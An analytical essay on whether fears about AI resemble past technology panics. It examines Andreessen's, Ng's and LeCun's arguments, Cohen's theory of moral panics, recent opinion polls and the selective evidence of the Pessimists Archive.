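# Past Technology Panics and Fears About AI

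## The argument from past technology panics

A technology panic is intense, widespread worry about a new technology, usually about its effect on the young or on social order. Critics have raised such alarms about novels, railways, radio, comics, video games and, most recently, social media. Many investors and engineers respond to alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) by pointing to this history. They say that people have always been afraid of new inventions and the inventions turned out fine, so AI probably will too.

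The best-known version of this argument is *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, who led the team behind the Mosaic web browser in the early 1990s and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen claimed that every new technology that matters, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet, has set off a moral panic (a surge of public concern out of proportion to the harm). He wrote that the panic spreads like a contagion and convinces people that the technology will destroy the world, society, or both. As evidence, he pointed readers to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old alarms about new inventions. The essay appeared on 6 June 2023, about a week after a group of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a public statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear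 war. Fortune (2023) reported that several AI optimists tried that week to push back against an increasingly influential "doom narrative".

Andreessen then conceded that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, often the same technologies that did a great deal of good, so a panic does not prove that there is nothing to worry about. People who repeat his argument tend to leave this out. He objected that a panic is "by its very nature irrational" and inflates a concern that may be legitimate until serious problems become harder to deal with. The writer Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, observed that in this passage Andreessen lists the technologies he approves of but names none of the ones that went badly.

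If a panic can form around a real danger, as Andreessen concedes, then showing that the public is panicking about AI does not settle whether AI is dangerous. He seems to see this, because he gives other reasons for doubting that AI will cause human extinction. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is "math – code – computers" with no goals of its own and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asks what testable hypothesis the people who fear extinction have to offer, and what would falsify it. These arguments don't depend on the history of past panics, so a reader could accept them and reject the argument from history, or the reverse.

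Andreessen also claims that the alarm serves some people's interests. He borrows a pattern that economists named after American Prohibition in the 1920s. "Baptists" sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while "bootleggers" made fortunes selling it illegally once the law had removed their competitors. In the AI debate, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely expect catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from rules that keep start-ups and open-source developers out of the market. He argues that the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He says Congress presented it to the public as a fix for banks that were "too big to fail", but it left those banks larger. He also counts paid AI safety researchers and ethicists among the bootleggers.

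This part of the case is weaker than it looks. Jacobs followed one of Andreessen's links for people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. Andreessen has interests too. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world,’*, pointed out that AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in. A claim can be true even if the person repeating it has an interest in it, and Andreessen himself says that identifying the actors and impugning their motives is not enough.

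### Shorter versions

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for teaching machine learning, took up the argument within days, but with more hesitation. In his newsletter letter *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, Ng (2023) called Andreessen's point about predictable panics sound and repeated some of the Pessimists Archive's examples, including the fear that elevators would cause brain fever. He added that the current fear of AI felt similar to him but was "more intense" and had "buy-in from prominent scientists". He said he respected some of those scientists and would ask them how AI could lead to extinction.

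By Halloween Ng had done so, and he found the answers disappointingly vague. People told him that a bad actor might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might wipe out humanity inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, he wrote that he could no more prove that AI won't cause extinction than prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens here to destroy us. People often make this point alongside the argument from past panics, but it is a separate argument about who has the burden of proof, and its strength doesn't depend on whether people feared earlier technologies. Ng made the historical comparison more plainly in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, prepared for a US Senate forum on AI, where he classed AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology and called fears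 of catastrophe "vastly overhyped".

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, preferred to make the argument with jokes. Around New Year 2024 he posted a series of old scares on social media, which are collected in *Yann LeCun Tweets*. "Who knew that coffee destroyed the fabric of society", he wrote above one of them. Others concerned jazz, the typewriter and free public libraries, which a 1910 newspaper had compared to opium joints. He asked followers for their "typewriter P(doom)", a play on the term for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. A few weeks earlier, in a post collected on Hugging Face, he had written that technologies that increase people's communication and knowledge "always cause opposition" from those who want control and fear other humans. He also passed on a claim by the AI minister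 of the United Arab Emirates that an Ottoman ban on printing in 1515 had led to the empire's decline. The example implies that acting on fear of a technology does more harm than ignoring it.

At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024, Sarah Guo, founder of the venture firm Conviction, explained why she did not worry about extinction: "Everything from trains to electricity was considered the end of the world". *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, instead lists predicted catastrophes that were not about technology and never came, such as the population bomb and peak oil. It also includes a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, which it contrasts with a figure of seven million deaths from Covid-19 over three years. That example is odd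 because, although the pundit may have had the number wrong, a pandemic did arrive within months.

### The argument in four steps

None of these people writes out every step. In full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. New technologies regularly cause alarm.
2. The alarm has usually proved wrong.
3. Alarm about AI is of the same kind.
4. So alarm about AI is probably wrong too.

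The form of the reasoning is respectable, and people rely on it daily. It uses two ideas from forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone groups with a new case to estimate how the new case will turn out. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs within that class. The following sections examine whether the argument's premises hold.

Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm has gone off forty times, thirty-nine times because of burnt toast and once because of a fire. If the reference class is all forty alarms, the base rate of fire is one in forty. Someone who hears the alarm at breakfast and smells toast can reasonably stay calm. But if it goes off at three in the morning, when nobody is cooking, that base rate is a poor guide. The better reference class is alarms at night with the stove off, which is much smaller and may have a far higher rate of fire.

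In the argument about AI, the reference class is past alarms about new technologies, and the base rate is the share of them that proved wrong. Andreessen says that *every* important technology caused a panic, and LeCun says "always", but the argument would still work if a few inventions had caused none. It does require the alarms to have been about something comparable. On this point, Guo's statement that people thought trains would end the world goes well beyond the first premise, and it is a historical claim that can be checked.

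The second premise needs a count of past cases, or at least a fair impression of one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, complains that people usually offer a single example instead, arguing that AI will be fine because someone once worried about coffee and coffee was fine. One such case shows only that false alarms happen, which everybody already knew. Alexander suggests that the example may be meant to remind the listener of many needless panics. But then, he says, the speaker has to show that needless panics are more common than dangers people ignored, such as tobacco, lead in petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He doubts that anyone has done the counting or that anyone could.

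Alexander finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about advanced AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of releasing nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out the idea of the chain reaction. That, too, is a single case of an expert being wrong, and it is weak evidence about whether superintelligent AI is possible.

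Alexander's demand for a count is reasonable, but his comparison isn't quite the one the argument needs. The base rate depends on how many alarms proved false, so an ignored danger counts only if somebody raised an alarm about it. Rough experience is also still useful without an exact figure, and Alexander admits that insisting on a proper count would eliminate more than 90 percent of discourse. A sceptic about AI fears can therefore say that the rough record supports his view, provided he looked as hard for true alarms as for false ones.

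"Proved wrong" is also ambiguous. An alarm can fade because the danger never existed, or because engineers and lawmakers reduced a real danger. The second case would look like a false alarm to anyone who checked only whether the disaster happened.

Most of the disagreement about AI falls on the third premise. Andreessen's reference class is technologies that matter. LeCun's posts include drinks, music and libraries, the CSIS commentary groups AI with forecasts of mass death, and Ng's Senate statement groups it with electricity and the internet. These classes would give different base rates, and we can't tell from the historical record which one AI belongs to. Someone who thinks AI resembles the electric light will find the argument convincing. Someone who thinks it is the first technology that could act against its makers will say that the class is close to empty, so past cases are little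 help. Ng's remark about prominent scientists is an early sign of this difficulty, because he accepts the argument and still notices a difference.

The conclusion is only that the alarm is probably false. To conclude that we can ignore it, we also need a premise about how bad things would be if it were right. If a smoke alarm goes off while someone is making toast and the chance of a real fire is one in forty, they have a good reason not to call the fire brigade, but a poor reason to take out the alarm's battery.

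### Three kinds of fear about AI

Andreessen lists five fears about AI: that it will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do awful things. Grouping the fears into three kinds is more useful for comparing them with past ones.

**Social harm** is damage to people's minds, morals, rights or common life that falls well short of ending civilisation. Current worries include fabricated images, surveillance, and children who confide in chatbots. Emily Bender, a linguist whom Ng cites, thinks talk of doom draws attention away from harms that deserve it, such as discrimination and the pollution of the information ecosystem.

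**Loss of work** is the fear that machines will do people's jobs and leave them without other work. It was prominent enough in May 2026 for LeCun to argue against it. Fortune (2026) reported his advice that students should still go to college and not let fears about entry-level jobs put them off a field they enjoy.

**Catastrophe or extinction** is the fear that AI will kill a large part or all of humanity, or leave it permanently unable to recover. Some people building AI systems have this fear. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalled calling Dario Amodei, his co-founder at the AI company Anthropic, to say he was worried that Amodei's expectations about the technology kept coming true. Clark compared himself to someone staring at a pile of clothes in a dark room and seeing it begin to move.

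The categories overlap somewhat. Andreessen's "bad people" could be fraudsters, which is social harm, or the bioweapon makers whom Ng's acquaintances had in mind. Inequality belongs partly with work. But the distinction is useful because hardly anyone in this debate takes the same view of all three. Ng accepts bias and job displacement as real risks and says he is more worried about jobs than Andreessen is, but he struggles to see any meaningful risk of extinction. Andreessen, despite his talk of hysteria, agrees that AI will make it easier for criminals to do harm.

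The historical argument works differently for each kind of fear. Economists can measure what happened to jobs after past scares. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who summarised Andreessen's essay a month after it appeared, cited the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and wrote that after each such scare technology had created more jobs than it destroyed. He conceded that the concerns about AI and work "may well be in a class by themselves", but suggested that the coming shifts might resemble the earlier movement of workers out of farming and manufacturing. Social harm has no single measure like employment, and people still argue about whether some of the old fears were right. If a past warning of human extinction had been correct, nobody would have survived to record it.

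Public discussion mixes different kinds of warnings about AI. In 2026 LeCun complained that some high school students had become depressed after reading that AI would take their jobs and then cause human extinction, and he called the combined effect of the warnings "extremely destructive". In 2023 Ng had described students who were apprehensive about AI because they did not want to be part of something that might end humanity. Both men offered only anecdotes, and LeCun was referring to a small proportion of students.

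## What a moral panic is, and whether concern about AI is one

Andreessen took the phrase "moral panic" from sociology, which defines it more strictly than he does. The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of how Britain reacted in the 1960s to two groups of young people, the Mods and the Rockers. Most of the book is about how newspapers, magistrates and politicians interpreted the young people's behaviour.

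Stanley Cohen wrote that societies go through moral panics now and then. People come to see some condition, episode or group as a threat to society's values. The mass media describe it in stereotypes, "editors, bishops, politicians and other right-thinking people" condemn it, and experts offer diagnoses and cures. The authorities devise a way of coping or, more often, fall back on an old one. Then the problem disappears, fades from view or gets worse.

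### The Mods and Rockers

Cohen's case began at Clacton, a small resort on the east coast of England, over Easter 1964. It was the coldest Easter Sunday in eighty years, and young visitors had little to do. Some of them scuffled on the pavements, threw stones, broke windows and wrecked a few beach huts, and one boy fired a starting pistol into the air. Police arrested 97 people, and the local authority put the damage at £513.

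Every national newspaper except *The Times* gave the story a leading report the next morning. The *Daily Telegraph*'s headline was "Day of Terror by Scooter Groups". The papers described gangs of well-off youths from London who had ridden in on motorbikes and scooters to attack holidaymakers. Cohen checked this picture against court records, local newspapers, interviews and what he saw at later Bank Holidays. He found no structured gangs, and most of the young people had come by train or coach or had hitchhiked. The Clacton offenders had an average of fifteen shillings for the whole weekend. The police charged 24 of the 97, about a tenth of them with offences involving violence, and one charge concerned an ice cream worth sevenpence. Cohen still thought the two days had been unpleasant and sometimes frightening for the people there.

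Besides exaggerating the trouble, reporters assumed it would happen again. They asked young people about their plans for the next Bank Holiday and wrote stories even when nothing happened. In 1965 the *Daily Mirror* headed a report from a peaceful seaside town "Hastings – Without Them". The names also changed meaning. "Mod" had referred to a taste in clothes but came to mean a delinquent, and eventually a scooter or a fur-collared anorak was enough to provoke hostility. By then the Mods and Rockers were what Cohen called folk devils, types of people whom a society holds up as reminders of what its members should not be.

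Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, a review of the field, identifies four groups in Cohen's account: the media, the public, the police and politicians, and the moral entrepreneurs, who campaign to have something condemned or banned. Together they turned a local nuisance into a national problem. Parliament strengthened a drugs bill it was already passing and introduced a law on criminal damage as a direct response. Cohen thought these measures were as much ritual as remedy. At Whitsun 1966, the police in Clacton had a special Mods and Rockers patrol with walkie-talkies and used it to help two lost little boys.

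The public had nearly forgotten the two groups by the early 1970s. Cohen suggested that panics end because people get bored, because other worries become fashionable, or because campaigners raise one false alarm too many and lose credibility. He later admitted that this was guesswork.

In his introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Stanley Cohen warned that calling something a moral panic does not imply that the thing doesn't exist or that the reaction is a delusion. He also distinguished moral panics from scares about technical risk, though he thought the line between them was thin. He did not count the alarm over mad cow disease as a moral panic, because people treated it mainly as a question of safety. Fear of a dangerous machine could easily be classed as a scare about technical risk too.

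### Other accounts

In 1994 the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned Cohen's sequence into a checklist, which Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, describes as the standard one. It has five criteria:

- Concern: people worry more than before about the behaviour of some group and its consequences. Opinion polls, media coverage and lobbying are all evidence of it.
- Hostility: people see the group as an enemy of respectable society.
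- Consensus: there is at least a minimum of agreement, across society or in some segments of it, that the threat is real, serious and the group's fault.
- Disproportion: people worry more than the actual harm warrants.
- Volatility: the panic erupts suddenly and subsides as quickly.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda said that the concept of moral panic rests on disproportion. Critcher's example is a campaign in the United States in the early 1980s, whose supporters claimed that 1.5 million children went missing every year. Congress passed two laws in response. From 1985 journalists attacked the figure and attention declined. Missing children can be counted, so a sceptic could show that the figure was too high.

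Stuart Hall and his colleagues, in *Policing the Crisis* (1978), asked whose interests a panic serves. They studied the alarm over "mugging", a new word in Britain in 1972 for street robbery. The alarm lasted 13 months and peaked after a court gave three Birmingham youths unusually long sentences. Hall's group claimed, controversially, that street robbery had not risen. They described a closed circle in which journalists took their account of the problem from officials, put it into everyday language, and presented it to the officials as public opinion. In their view the panic was a symptom of a political crisis. They argued that a government losing its authority used the figure of the young black mugger to justify a tougher law-and-order campaign, while the public directed its anxiety about the state of the country at an easier target.

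All these panics were about people, but Kirsten Drotner, a Danish media scholar, used the term "media panic" for alarms about a medium itself, such as film or comics. In her account, adults raise the alarm, often teachers, librarians or critics with a professional stake, and they argue in heated moral terms about what the medium does to the young. Journalists both start the argument and spread it. Drotner noticed that each generation argues as if the debate were new, and the psychologist Amy Orben has since modelled this repetition as a cycle. A technology panic is much the same, but it can be about technologies other than media. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on Cohen to explain why legislators keep writing special laws for inventions, from the printing press to ChatGPT.

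### Criticisms

In the 1980s, the British sociologist P. A. J. Waddington replied to Hall's study of mugging by asking what a proportionate reaction would have looked like. To show that a reaction is excessive, we need a measure of the harm that doesn't depend on the reaction, and a rule for how much worry a given amount of harm deserves. Waddington thought people who spoke of moral panics lacked both.

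Cohen agreed that nobody can calculate the emotional weight of a murder, and that most of those who used the term had been left-wing or liberal writers exposing conservative alarms. But he thought the exaggeration was clear in many cases. If we know that about 200 people a year make false claims for asylum, then someone who says that bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is exaggerating, whatever our politics. He also thought that societies under-react, and said he would like to encourage something like a moral panic about massacres and torture abroad.

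Some critics wanted to drop the concept. Benjamin Cornwell and Annulla Linders studied the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s and concluded that the term was "virtually useless" as a guide to analysis. Goode replied in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality* that they had taken Cohen's comparison with natural disasters too literally, as if a moral panic required society to behave like people trapped in a burning building.

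Angela McRobbie and Sarah Thornton argued in 1995 that Cohen's model was out of date. It assumes a largely unified press and a target that can't answer back. Now that there are many more outlets and groups have learned to defend themselves, people contest a panic while it is happening. The argument about AI is a good example, since Andreessen's essay followed the scientists' statement within days. Sheldon Ungar (2001) added that newer anxieties about the environment and biology are global, often start among ordinary people, and have no obvious remedy, whereas the old panics were local and seemed to have one.

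### Concern

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that concern about AI is an unusual, "inverted" moral panic, because the executives of AI companies do much of the warning. They compare it with Cohen's sequence but not with Goode and Ben-Yehuda's list of criteria. Concern is the easiest of those criteria to meet, and AI meets it. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Associated Press, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

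The level of concern varies by risk. The Pulse of NH, in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, reported an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026. Of the respondents, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions, 54 percent that inequality will grow, and 33 percent that humans will go extinct.

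That last figure looks hard to reconcile with a Quinnipiac University poll. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". But the two questions differ, and someone can be somewhat concerned about a possible threat without thinking the risk is high. In Quinnipiac's poll 38 percent were very concerned, which is close to the ABC figure. Roughly a third of Americans, then, seem to see extinction as a likely danger, and a further third or more are uneasy about it.

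### Hostility

Many people are angry about AI. Luccioni and LaCroix, relying on press reports, list protests in India, Britain and France, and students who booed any mention of AI at graduation ceremonies. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam and vandalised Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, where the graffiti read "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

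But the anger has no single target. Posters at the protests that Luccioni and LaCroix describe showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own.

AI companies don't make good folk devils either. Cohen considered why the 1993 murder of the black teenager Stephen Lawrence, and the police racism that an inquiry found behind the failed investigation, never produced a full moral panic. One reason he gave was that a panic needs a soft target with little power, and the police had the power to deny or deflect the blame. AI executives have that kind of power too. In September several of them met President Trump at the White House, and he said they had signed a "constitution"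 to police themselves.

People who fear losing work to AI can blame employers and AI companies, which can defend themselves. Those worried about extinction can blame the same companies or the machine itself, which doesn't belong to society and so can't betray its morals. Some cases of social harm come closer to Cohen's pattern. Luccioni and LaCroix describe amateur detectives who accuse novelists of using AI to write. Some of the accused have lost book deals, and the suspicion has fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Like the teenagers at Clacton, the accused writers have little power and a supposed moral fault. Concern about AI therefore meets the hostility criterion only partly, and mostly in disputes over cheating and authenticity.

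### Consensus

Americans agree more on what to do about AI than on what the danger is. Quinnipiac found that 91 percent think guardrails for AI are important and that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the NORC poll, eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

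Opposition to data centres has also brought people together. San Francisco, the Canadian city of Hamilton, the state of New York and Thailand have all temporarily halted construction, according to Luccioni and LaCroix. In the same October poll, 76 percent of Democrats and about half of Republicans opposed new centres in the United States, and majorities in both parties opposed one near their homes (*Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a summary of the Washington Post's account by the Czech news site iDNES.cz). Less than two weeks before the midterm elections, the issue had become prominent in Senate races in Ohio and Michigan, and some Republican candidates were distancing themselves from the president over it. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, so these figures don't show how many share a view of AI itself.

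People agree less about the danger. In the October poll, 57 percent called AI bad for society and 42 percent called it good, and people divided almost evenly on whether it was good for them personally. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Majorities in both parties saw a high risk to jobs, while 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. Elites disagree as well, and Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax".

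There is a consensus about jobs but not about extinction. Goode and Ben-Yehuda require only a minimum of agreement in some segment of society, and even the fear of extinction would meet that standard. But the standard is so lenient that most political causes would meet it too.

### Volatility

YouGov said in September that concern was rising quickly, and a run of warnings about rogue AI agents came before Quinnipiac's poll. Both would fit the start of a panic. But in that poll, 53 percent said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March.

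The other half of the criterion is that the panic subsides, and we can't yet tell whether any of the three kinds of fear about AI will. Cohen called a "permanent moral panic" a contradiction in terms, because panics subside on their own. The British alarm over mugging lasted 13 months. Prominent scientists put the fear of extinction before the public in May 2023, and more than three years later it has not subsided. The fear that machines will take people's jobs is some two hundred years old and returns with new machines, so it may be many short panics or one long worry. The quarrels about cheating and fake images are more plausibly short-lived, as are most outcries about the habits of the young.

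### Disproportion

Polls, protests and headlines are evidence for the other criteria, which concern how worried people are, whom they blame, how far they agree and how fast their mood changes. But we can't judge from them how worried people ought to be. We have to look at AI itself to judge that, and the three kinds of fear differ most on this point.

Concern about AI's social harms involves separate claims, and researchers can check many of them. Luccioni and LaCroix cite a study that found early fears about AI companions replacing human relationships were often exaggerated. They also argue that data centres put real strain on power grids and water supplies. If both claims are right, the public worries too much about AI companions but reasonably about data centres, and a single verdict on "concern about AI" would obscure that difference.

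Luccioni and LaCroix say that employers in the United States have cited AI as the reason for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026. That is a small number in a country where employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, and an employer may name AI because it sounds better than falling sales. These figures also describe only the present, and the 65 percent who see a high risk were asked what the growth of AI will do. For now, economists can only compare that fear with forecasts.

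Extinction has no past harm to measure, so whether worry about it is excessive depends on how probable it is. About eight billion people are alive. If the chance that AI kills everyone is one in a thousand, the expected number of deaths is eight million, and it would be odd to call a worried public hysterical. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected number is eight, and the present level of worry is far too high. The polls would look the same in both cases. Luccioni and LaCroix call the extinction scenarios speculative. That is fair, but it means we don't know the probability well, which is different from knowing that it is low. Cohen thought predictions were open to scrutiny like any other claim. Scrutinizing these predictions would mean examining arguments about how AI systems work, such as Andreessen's claim that they have no goals of their own.

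Exaggeration is part of the sociological definition of a moral panic, so anyone who uses the term in that sense has to show that a fear is exaggerated before applying the label, and cannot use the label as evidence that it is. Luccioni and LaCroix, like most people who call the alarm about AI a moral panic, instead treat the exaggeration as part of what they have observed.

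## The Pessimists Archive and the problem of selected examples

Andreessen and Ng both argue that people exaggerate the dangers of new technology, and both took their examples from the Pessimists Archive. The archive is a collection of newspaper clippings in which people condemn inventions that hardly anyone objects to today.

Two projects have used the name Pessimists Archive. Jason Feifer, editor in chief of Entrepreneur magazine, used it for a podcast that traced the history of things that worried people. He renamed the show *Build For Tomorrow*, announcing in *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?* that an optimistic show needed an optimistic name. In an episode made during the Covid-19 pandemic, Feifer said that people had worried that novels would destroy children's brains, then accepted novels and worried about radio, then accepted radio and worried about video games. He concluded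 that fear "does have an endpoint", after which people forget that the thing was ever controversial. His claim is about how long people stay afraid, and people can stop fearing something that still harms them.

Louis Anslow, a writer and technologist, runs the collection and a newsletter. He thinks people can best overcome their fear of new things by looking back at what earlier generations feared. He hopes this will help people avoid moral panic and "incumbent protectionism", meaning established businesses using the law to keep out rivals. Anslow and his backers are open about taking a side. The website carries the logos of organisations that support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress".

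### What it holds on AI and computers

The newsletter's most popular pieces, as listed by the Pessimists Archive, include ones about the Walkman, the beepers that alarmed parents and lawmakers before smartphones, and factory-made ice, which the older ice trade attacked as unnatural. Other pieces compare an old alarm with a current one about AI. On Freethink, Anslow describes an attempt to ban fake photographs in the United States in 1912 and suggests that lawmakers could learn from it about AI images. He also notes that the US government once classed a Macintosh computer as a munition, and wonders whether today's AI rules will look as outdated. A recent issue, reproduced in Reletter's *Pessimists Archive Newsletter*, compares a New York bill against using AI for legal aid with the state's 1936 ban on free legal advice over the radio, adopted after lawyers' associations protested.

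His most direct treatment of AI is *The Original AI Doomer*, which Pessimists Archive published three days before Andreessen's essay. It is about Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1959 speech, Wiener recalled that the English writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would out-evolve people and rule them. Wiener granted that this had not happened, but thought it might, because machines had since advanced so quickly. He said that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Arthur Samuel, a computer expert at IBM, replied that a machine has no will and that only what someone has put into it can come out.

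Anslow concludes that the debate has not changed in 75 years. In his account, Butler's prophecy failed, Wiener's failed, and people once again insist that this time is different. The old and new debates do resemble each other, since Samuel's reply to Wiener is close to Andreessen's remark about the toaster. But Wiener warned that the catastrophe would come nearer as machines became more capable, and the machines of 1960 were not very capable. A reader commenting on the article thought that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard such machines would be to build, and that a worry with so long a history might be well grounded. The lack of a catastrophe so far is better evidence that Wiener misjudged the timing than that he was wrong about the danger.

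Anslow has since made a stronger claim. According to the episode notes in Audible's *Why the AI Panic is a Lie (And It's a Good Thing)*, he argues that AI hysteria "isn't about safety - it's about power" and identifies seven groups, from politicians to protectionists, that have tried to ban new things over the centuries. The notes to another interview, also on Audible, describe fear from the ruling class as "a powerful sign of progress". In The Guardian's *Black Mirror's pessimism porn won't lead us to a better future* (2025), he blames the television series for shaping how the public imagines technology.

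Anslow does not dismiss every worry. Stephen McBride, co-founder of the Rational Optimist Society, described one interview with him in *New Podcast* as being about "the only AI fear worth serious consideration", though McBride does not name the fear in his notes. Anslow can also be more careful in print. In a July 2024 article for The Daily Beast, he wrote that deepfakes (realistic fabricated videos or recordings) had not caused the electoral chaos that experts had predicted, and the headline ended with the word "Yet".

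### The case for the archive

The clippings show that mistaken alarm often sounds reasonable. Anslow reports that in the 1850s people feared telegrams would spread misinformation, addict the young and help impersonators. Readers who know this will be slower to trust the feeling that a new technology is unlike anything before it, because people felt the same way about the telegram.

Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten made this point when discussing a complaint about disrespectful young people that is usually credited to Plato. One reader suggested that if old people have always described the young in the same words, they may do so whatever the young are like. We would then learn nothing from their impressions and would need proper measurements. The same could be true of technology. If critics make the same complaints about every invention, we can't learn which inventions are harmful from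 the complaints.

The archive also has many examples of warnings from people with a financial stake. Ice merchants attacked artificial ice, and telephone companies tried to have cheap internet calls banned in the 1990s. Another reader thought that people who cite old scares rely on a rule of thumb that threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" usually come to nothing. The rule is sensible, and Andreessen's story of the bootleggers relies on it too, but it is harder to apply to scientists who warn against their own field.

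### Scott Alexander on the coffee argument

In 2024 Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten about what he called the "coffeepocalypse", a long thread about old fears of coffee. Its moral was that coffee turned out to be safe and AI would too. He compared this to concluding that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He then tried to find an interpretation in which the argument made sense.

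Perhaps the speaker means that most technologies turn out well. Alexander rejects this because people use the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. His objection is not strong, because it shows only that some people have a broader principle in mind. Someone who did mean technologies would be making a reasonable claim.

Another possible principle is that predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, but the examples don't fit it. Nobody said that coffee would end the world, and people who warned of overpopulation expected many deaths, not the end of humanity. Alexander adds that some predictions of mass death have come true, and names the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. One of his readers knew someone who would answer that nobody predicted those long in advance. That reply seems fair, since Alexander needs examples of correct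 warnings and mostly gives examples of disasters.

More modestly, the coffee story might teach humility, because people who were sure of a danger have been wrong before. Alexander answers that one person winning the lottery doesn't oblige anyone else to think they might win. A single counterexample refutes only someone who is completely certain, and few people are. If the story is meant to recall many other needless panics, the speaker needs the count that Alexander asked for. He adds that it doesn't help to say people tend to worry too much, because someone else can reply that people tend to ignore danger.

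His last attempt is the most useful. Suppose someone argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. A hundred things may matter in a war, and each side will be better at some of them. If the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, the tanks are almost no evidence, because the speaker was bound to find something. If an impartial observer happened on the tanks, we should become slightly more confident in a Russian victory. Similarly, a coffee scare drawn at random from all past alarms would be very weak evidence about alarms in general, and one chosen because it was silly would be no evidence. Alexander ended by admitting that he still didn't know what people who use the argument are thinking.

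He also reported that the coffee fear was partly right. Kings worried that people would plot in coffee houses, and Charles II of England ordered them closed in December 1675 but gave up within days after protests. Alexander says organising in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution of 1688 and to the French Revolution. In July 1789 the journalist Camille Desmoulins did call Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before the crowd took the Bastille. Historians can argue about how much the coffee houses mattered, but Anslow also credits them with a great deal, and McBride's notes say that coffee "helped trigger the Enlightenment". Alexander and Anslow both think coffee helped to change politics, and the kings' fear looks foolish mainly because we are glad of the change.

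### What gets left out

Anslow looks for alarms that now seem absurd, so a warning normally enters the collection only after it has failed. In an endorsement that the Pessimists Archive displays, Ng wondered whether statements about AI and extinction would appear on the site "after the current wave of alarm" had died down. Those statements would never qualify if they turned out to be correct.

Warnings that proved right are missing for the same reason. Alexander lists leaded petrol among the dangers that people worried about too little. That is true of the public, but some scientists did warn about it. Several workers at an American refinery died of lead poisoning in 1924, and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned a government conference the next year that leaded petrol would slowly poison the public. Officials allowed it back on sale, and the United States didn't begin to phase it out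 until the 1970s. Henderson's warning doesn't sound hysterical now, so someone collecting examples of hysteria would leave it out.

Some harms produced no clippings because nobody raised an alarm. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous refrigerants, and chemists did not discover until 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer. Cases like this show that people can fail to notice a danger, and they raise our estimate of how often new technologies are dangerous, though they don't change the share of alarms that were false.

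A clipping shows that somebody printed something, but not how many readers agreed or whether the editor ran it as a joke. Some famous panics hardly happened. Anslow himself calls the panic over the 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* a media hoax. The best-known version of the ancient complaint about the young, in which children love luxury and show contempt for authority, comes from a student's dissertation published in 1907. Feifer's evidence that Europeans once feared the potato as the "Devil's Apple" was a clip from a YouTube history channel.

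Sceptics also count as false alarms some warnings that did not come true because people acted on them. Alexander's readers mentioned the ozone layer and the millennium bug, a fault in computer dates that programmers spent years correcting before 2000. The millennium bug is a less clear example, since one reader recalled that about half of small businesses had done nothing about it, and he was still puzzled by how little damage followed.

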